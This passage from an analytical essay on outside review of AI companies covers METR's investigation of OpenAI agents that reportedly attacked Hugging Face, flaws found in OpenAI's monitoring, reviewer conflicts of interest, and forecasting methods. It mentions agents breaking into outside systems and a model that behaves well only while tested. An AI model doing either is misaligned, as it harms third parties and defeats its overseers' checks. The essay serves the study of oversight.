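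The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together and then to fill gaps in the data. The investigators had assumed that "PHASEONE," a term in the agents' messages and reasoning, was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to studying what the agents did between June 26 and July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore described the agents' reasoning in detail but couldn't examine the staff's, such as whether managers had good grounds for thinking the tests were safe. An investigation of motivated reasoning would have to start with the staff decisions that OpenAI excluded.

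Before publication, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, except where noted, they had lost nothing important to their conclusions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis was 91 pages long, and the report OpenAI released the same day was 37.

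The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR wanted these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyze the training data. In October, METR reported that a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

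### Promises of wider access

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already promised to do. Koch and his coauthors quote him as calling it "a great idea." About two weeks later, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which means no court can enforce it. Koch and his coauthors objected that under a voluntary system, a company can share what it likes and hide the rest.

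OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups and thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord. But he argued that they fell short of Altman's promise and worried that OpenAI had mentioned only the accord when it announced them.

One of the four groups, Apollo Research, soon complained. It studies whether AI models secretly work against people, and was to have six evaluators at OpenAI for four months. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching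 a definite conclusion. If Apollo's account is right, it will learn little about whether the rest of the training is safe.

Congress could replace these promises with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

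| | Gujarat reform | METR's review of Anthropic | Hugging Face investigation | White House accord | Bills in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewer | Researchers at random; software since 2015 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company | The government, for evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee, but used free model access | No enforceable rule | Open until a bill passes |
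| Who sees what | Auditors measure pollution at the plant; the regulator gets their report | METR sees some private evidence; the public sees the review | Investigators see full transcripts; the public sees up to 30 direct quotations | Whatever the company agrees to share | Government evaluators would work inside companies under the SAFE AI Act draft |
| Who can block publication | Nobody formally, but about 30 percent of plants filed no report | Anthropic, by veto or redaction | OpenAI, by redacting nonpublic information | No enforceable rule | Open until a bill passes |
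| Who checks the reviewer | Engineering colleges repeat 20 percent of readings | No formal repeat check | No formal repeat check | No enforceable rule | Open until a bill passes |
| Who can act on the findings | The regulator, which can close a plant | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company | A new regulator, which could block a model |

METR's refusal to take payment avoids the most obvious problem with Gujarat's old system, but the company still picks its reviewer. The resulting selection effect can distort results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five evaluators would sincerely put the risk from a model at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent. If the company keeps inviting the two it finds easiest to work with, and those are the two least worried, the published estimates will average 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for all five.

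Gujarat solved this problem while keeping its private auditors. An AI regulator could similarly collect a fixed fee from each developer, assign it one of several approved evaluators at random, and have a second evaluator rerun a random sample of the first one's tests. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, each would quickly get to know every company, but no company could reject strict evaluators.

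### Friendship and access

Outside reviewers may be too close to the people they review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners who work at one. The field also relies on a small circle of donors, one of which is Transformer's main funder.

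These ties could bias reviewers in either direction. Reviewers may go easy on a friend's work, but many also entered the field because they fear powerful AI. A paper quoted in Transformer warns that such researchers may be too quick to see "rogue" behavior in a model. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because a reviewer could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still trust one company's safeguards too much.

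Defenders reply that few people have the necessary skills, and that close relationships make it easier to share information. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic supports this. But Anthropic's rule is that external reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Applied strictly, this could exclude many of the best-qualified people. One solution is to bring in specialists from other fields for the parts of a review that don't require knowledge of AI. For example, a survey statistician could have spotted the main flaws in Anthropic's staff survey.

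Access may influence reviewers much as fees influenced the auditors in Gujarat. METR was unusually open about this in a footnote to the Hugging Face report. The investigators wrote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They said they had worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

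This doesn't show that they softened any finding, and a report describing 700 agents attacking another company is unlikely to have pleased OpenAI. The concern wasn't selfish, since the public would lose if companies stopped inviting investigators. But that makes it a mission incentive, which is harder to guard against than a fee. The coin-jar experiments also suggest that readers won't fully correct for a bias even when they're told about it.

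Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI shows that reviewers can risk their access when they think a company has broken its word. It would be better if the law guaranteed access, so that a company couldn't shut out a reviewer for being blunt, just as plants under Gujarat's reform couldn't dismiss an auditor for reporting a high reading. OpenAI's recent dismissal of Tomek Korbak, METR's contact during the investigation, shows why the law should also protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions.

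### Weak methods and company secrets

Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure the most important risks. In Gujarat, auditors and the people who checked them used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant the auditor was wrong. Two good AI evaluators could get different results because they used different tests, spent different amounts of time getting the model to do its best, or disagreed about whether the model had detected that it was being tested. A bonus for matching the second team's results might then reward reviewers for guessing what that team would report. Official approval based on weak tests could also reassure people more than it should.

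But some of the work is easy for outsiders to repeat. A second team can rerun a test, recount survey answers or check whether a result depends on a few odd cases. Reviewers can also find a gap in an argument without a reliable measure of the danger, as METR did when it pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. Because methods for measuring the danger are weak, a reviewer's approval is not proof of safety. The judgment still should not be left to the company, which has to use the same methods and has more to lose from bad news.

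Companies also worry about security. An evaluator who can see training methods or unreleased models could leak them, or thieves could target the evaluator instead of the company. Rivals could learn how to build stronger models, which might make the world less safe.

The risk that outside reviewers will leak confidential information is serious, but companies already accept a similar risk from their own staff. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete version of each risk report, so giving it to six outside reviewers would add at most 3 percent to the number of readers. Reviewers can also work on the company's premises and use its computers, as the investigators did at OpenAI.

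Publishing evidence is riskier than showing it to reviewers, so when a company redacts some of it, readers need the reviewer to tell them how much the redactions matter. METR said that the passages hidden from the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had little influence on its conclusions, so readers lost little. In the October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to rely much more on METR's judgment. A second reviewer, chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could read the same hidden evidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusion, without publishing any of it.

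## Tracking predictions

If an outside reviewer tells a company that its risk estimate looks too low, the company can reply that it interprets the evidence differently. Later events sometimes settle the disagreement, but only if both sides wrote down what they expected to happen, by what date, and how likely they thought it was.

### Words and numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence officials called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility." In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds this meant. Kent had meant about 65 percent, and the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. No attack came, but the phrase fitted all their estimates, so nobody had to admit a mistake.

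People who want a particular answer can exploit the looseness of verbal probabilities without noticing. Someone who called a loss "somewhat possible" can later decide the phrase meant something else. In *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, Piercey (2009) used an accounting exercise in which people had a conclusion they preferred. Their assessments were more biased in words than in numbers, yet the verbal ones seemed easier to justify.

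AI companies mostly describe risk in words too. When Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers couldn't tell how large the increase was. The "under 50 percent" option in its staff survey was hardly more precise. An employee who writes "3 percent" can be just as biased as one who writes "low", but can't later claim to have meant 30 percent.

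### The Brier score

The usual way to grade such numbers is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose the invented company has ten capability thresholds, and its staff give each one a 10 percent chance of being crossed within a year. If three are crossed, the staff score (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.25. If they had said 30 percent every time, they would have scored (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10, or 0.21. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent every time would also have scored 0.25, so the staff's expertise did not improve their score.

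The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. An employee who believes an event has a 30 percent chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 30 percent and 0.25 for forecasting 10 percent. But the score doesn't show the direction of an error, since a forecast of 50 percent also has an expected penalty of 0.25. To find a bias, the company has to compare the average forecast (10 percent here) with how often the events happened (30 percent).

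Even that gap could be bad luck, because three or more crossings would still happen about 7 percent of the time if each threshold really had a 10 percent chance. The company would need about 25 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 30 percent from one of 10 percent. It would need more if one unusually strong model could cross several thresholds at once.

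Staff who consistently predicted too few threshold crossings may have misjudged how fast AI was improving rather than engaged in motivated reasoning. If so, they should also have underestimated welcome results of that progress, such as sales. If they instead predicted too many on-time launches, both errors would favor what the company wanted. Comparing their predictions with outsiders' answers to the same questions would provide a further check.

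### The odds of losing a space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

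The managers could consult the record of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that great care might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials disregarded this record, arguing that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0."

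The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The fairest test of the two estimates counts only the 110 flights after Challenger, since that loss prompted the question. The chance of losing at least one more shuttle on those flights was 67 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 900 by the managers'. NASA also made the shuttle safer after 1986, so the test favored the managers' estimate.

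Engineers disagreed about the risk too. For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The people with the most to lose from a high estimate gave the lowest ones, but a few estimates for one type of engine are weak evidence of a general pattern.

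Feynman left open whether the managers had exaggerated their figure to protect NASA's funding, which would be deliberate spin, or had sincerely believed it, which could well be motivated reasoning. The flight record shows that the figure was wrong, but not why the managers gave it.

### Betting inside companies

Staff who expect trouble for reporting bad news may not write down an honest forecast, but a prediction market gives them a reason to. Employees trade contracts that pay, for example, 100 points if a product launches on time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 points implies a 30 percent chance of an on-time launch, and anyone who thinks that is too high or too low can try to profit by selling or buying.

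Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied such markets at Google, Ford and a third firm, which their 2013 draft named as Koch Industries. The markets were more accurate than company experts at all three. At Ford, where employees predicted weekly car sales, the market's mean squared error was 25 percent lower than the official forecaster's. Mean squared error is calculated the same way as the Brier score, but here it measures errors in sales forecasts instead of forecasts of yes-or-no events. Ford's data covered only 13 weeks, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

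Google's employees were too optimistic and overpaid for contracts on outcomes that were good for the company. They did this mainly when betting on whether projects would finish on time, which they could control most directly. They showed no significant optimism about product quality or demand. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success, and new employees were more optimistic than longer-serving ones. The draft also reports optimism at Ford about which new features customers would like, but this is based on only 15 days of trading.

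Some of Google's traders may have been using spin to impress their managers, but another finding in the draft suggests that much of the optimism was sincere. When Google's share price rose by 2 percent, traders soon paid 3 to 4 percentage points more for good outcomes. The effect vanished within two days, so traders probably hadn't learned anything lasting about the projects. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to company-wide moods. The finding shows judgments of a company's projects moving with its share price, but it doesn't isolate the effect of equity, because a cheerful office could have caused this even if nobody owned shares.

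The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. More experienced traders bet against it and made money, and people who lost tended to stop trading. Programmers and staff at the two largest offices, who knew the company well but mostly weren't working on the project they were betting on, helped correct the insiders' optimism. An AI company could likewise let staff from other teams forecast a model's test results.

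The markets also helped counter the suppression of bad news. Google had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail. A leader told a company meeting that the staff had predicted this and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing." The leader also announced changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter.

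But Google left its most confidential projects out of its prediction markets, which covered only a little over 60 percent of its quarterly goals. A market on whether a model can help someone make a virus would be at least as sensitive as those projects. Accuracy also didn't guarantee that a company would keep its markets. Information Transfer Economics (2015), an economics blog, relays a comment by the economist Robin Hanson that the companies had discontinued theirs. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google later started a new one.

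### Deciding what counts before the result

A forecast is of little use if the company can later change what counts as a failure. NASA did this with the blades in the shuttle's fuel pumps. Its original rule limited a part's use to half the time that two test samples had run without failing. Then cracks appeared in some blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Counting a crack as a failure, as American aviation regulators do, would have implied a limit of about half that time, but NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It then defended its standards by counting only a complete break as a failure, a definition under which, Feynman wrote, no engine had yet failed.

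Medical researchers now try to prevent such changes by registering trials. Before they have results, they publicly name the main outcome that will decide whether the treatment worked. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all of which had been registered, 2 (8 percent) did.

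Twelve of the registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the trials could have reported success, not far below the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because it compares outcomes within the same trials rather than trials from two periods.

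The comparison over time is weaker. Registration became standard across the trials at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder to show that an additional drug helps, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some rival explanations, such as a move away from placebos, but they warn that their small sample can't show that registration caused the change. A better study would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

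The six reviewers at the invented company could have registered their five tests before running them, writing down the time limit, how many passes would count as alarming, and what they would do about signs that the model had seen a question before. They could still have set aside the two passes for a good reason, but they would have had to disclose in the system card that they had departed from the plan, and a reader could have asked why they hadn't checked the failures.

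### How forecasts about AI have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI, including his own. Superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "six months" from a company leader to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

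Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already at $100 billion in July.

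These misses are less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters, like Todd, assumed it would slow partway back to the old trend. That one mistake would make dozens of forecasts wrong. Other forecasters did better on a narrower set of questions. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts in one survey about 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on a hard mathematics test, and the best model got 40.7 percent. The main exception was a hacking test, the one most directly related to a dangerous ability, where they expected 62 percent and the best model reached 82 percent.

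Company leaders had a commercial incentive to predict fast progress, and they came closest to the truth. But it is hard to learn much about their judgment from a period when events went the way they hoped. They also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can compare their Brier scores with the superforecasters'.

Being right about what AI can do doesn't show that someone is right about how dangerous it is. An executive may correctly predict that a model will find thousands of software flaws and still be wrong about whether its safeguards will stop criminals from using it, or whether the model will stay within its instructions. Incentives could also lead the same person to judge capabilities well and dangers badly, because a highly capable model sells, while a finding that it is dangerous can delay the sale.

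Forecasting skill doesn't carry over reliably even from one question about AI progress to another. According to Todd, most of the forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that users of a forecasting site had underestimated AI's progress on tests but overestimated other measures, such as growth in computing power. A company that wants to know whether its staff judge danger well therefore has to score them on questions about danger.

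### What can be scored before a catastrophe

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it, and lesser catastrophes are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored in time. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without it.

The Brier score also does little to separate good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. Over the shuttle's 135 flights, the managers' forecast scores 0.0148 and the engineers' 0.0146, although the actual record was about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily and separates the two clearly, but only after an accident has occurred.

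Feynman argued for counting near failures, because if the chance of disaster isn't tiny, smaller troubles should show up first. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on flights before the Challenger accident. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which the seal would have failed, and officials called this "a safety factor of three." The seals weren't designed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody fully understood them. A forecast of no erosion would have been proved wrong years before the accident.

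AI companies can forecast many similar events, including security incidents, failed safeguards and surprising test results. In the table, a fictional company gives a probability for each event in the first half of the year and commits to a response.

| Event by June 30 | Forecast | If it happens |
|---|---|---|
| An outside team gets past the safeguards on virus questions within 100 hours | 10% | The company blocks all such questions until the team fails for another 100 hours |
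| A model breaks into a real outside system during a test | 3% | Tests with internet access stop until an outside reviewer has examined the cause |
| Monitoring fails on any platform for more than a day | 15% | An outside group checks every platform |
| The next model passes at least four of the five virus tests | 20% | The stronger safeguards apply, whatever staff think of the passes |

The company can also commit to how much each event would change its estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose staff think there is a 90 percent chance that their safeguards are strong and a 10 percent chance that they are weak. They give the outside team a 5 percent chance of beating strong safeguards and a 40 percent chance of beating weak ones. If the team succeeds, the probability that the safeguards are weak rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.045), or 47 percent. If staff put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent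 with strong safeguards and 3 percent with weak ones, their overall estimate should rise from about 0.4 percent to 1.5 percent. Having written this down beforehand, they would find it harder to call the team's success a fluke and leave their estimate unchanged.

The 0.1 and 3 percent figures remain guesses, because no small event can check them. A quiet six months could also mislead, because a model that knows when people are testing it might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Scoring near failures works best for dangers that grow out of ordinary carelessness and worst for a model that deliberately hides what it can do.

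A company could also make its record look good by choosing easy questions or by deciding that an incident doesn't count. Outsiders should therefore add some of the questions and judge the results. Staff may work harder to prevent an incident because they forecast it. That is fine, but they should write down what they changed, because otherwise the forecast would look too pessimistic.

### Who publishes such forecasts

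No leading AI company appears to publish dated probabilities for events like these and then score them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does list company commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the right safeguards are ready. In these commitments, companies state what they would do in that situation, but not how likely they think it is. Critics also question how firm the commitments are. Mowshowitz argued that nothing in the third version of Anthropic's policy amounts to a commitment, although the policy does include conditions for a delay.

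Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Companies may set goals that they expect to miss some of the time. Google, for instance, advised its staff to set goals they would meet about 65 percent of the time. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's forecasting from a missed goal unless the company gave its chance of meeting it. METR (2025) included a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample safety framework, and dated probabilities would fit naturally there.

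Outsiders have done more to track predictions. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publicly graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It conceded that the race between American companies was closer than it had expected, with the leader up to two months ahead instead of three to nine. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a 78 percent chance that Anthropic would report a particular kind of risk determination or new safeguard by May 2027.

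AI systems could make such outside forecasts cheap enough to run before every launch. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. They seem weaker on conditional questions too, such as how likely an incident would be if a company launched a model now, which someone deciding on a launch needs to know.

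Changing a threshold can also make a forecast impossible to score. In July 2025, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached…* (2025), asked when the company would report crossing its research thresholds. Only two people made forecasts, and they expected the first crossing in August 2027. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a different one, which it announced it had met that November, so the forecasters were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A company could avoid this by continuing to report results under the old definition until every forecast that relied on it has come due.
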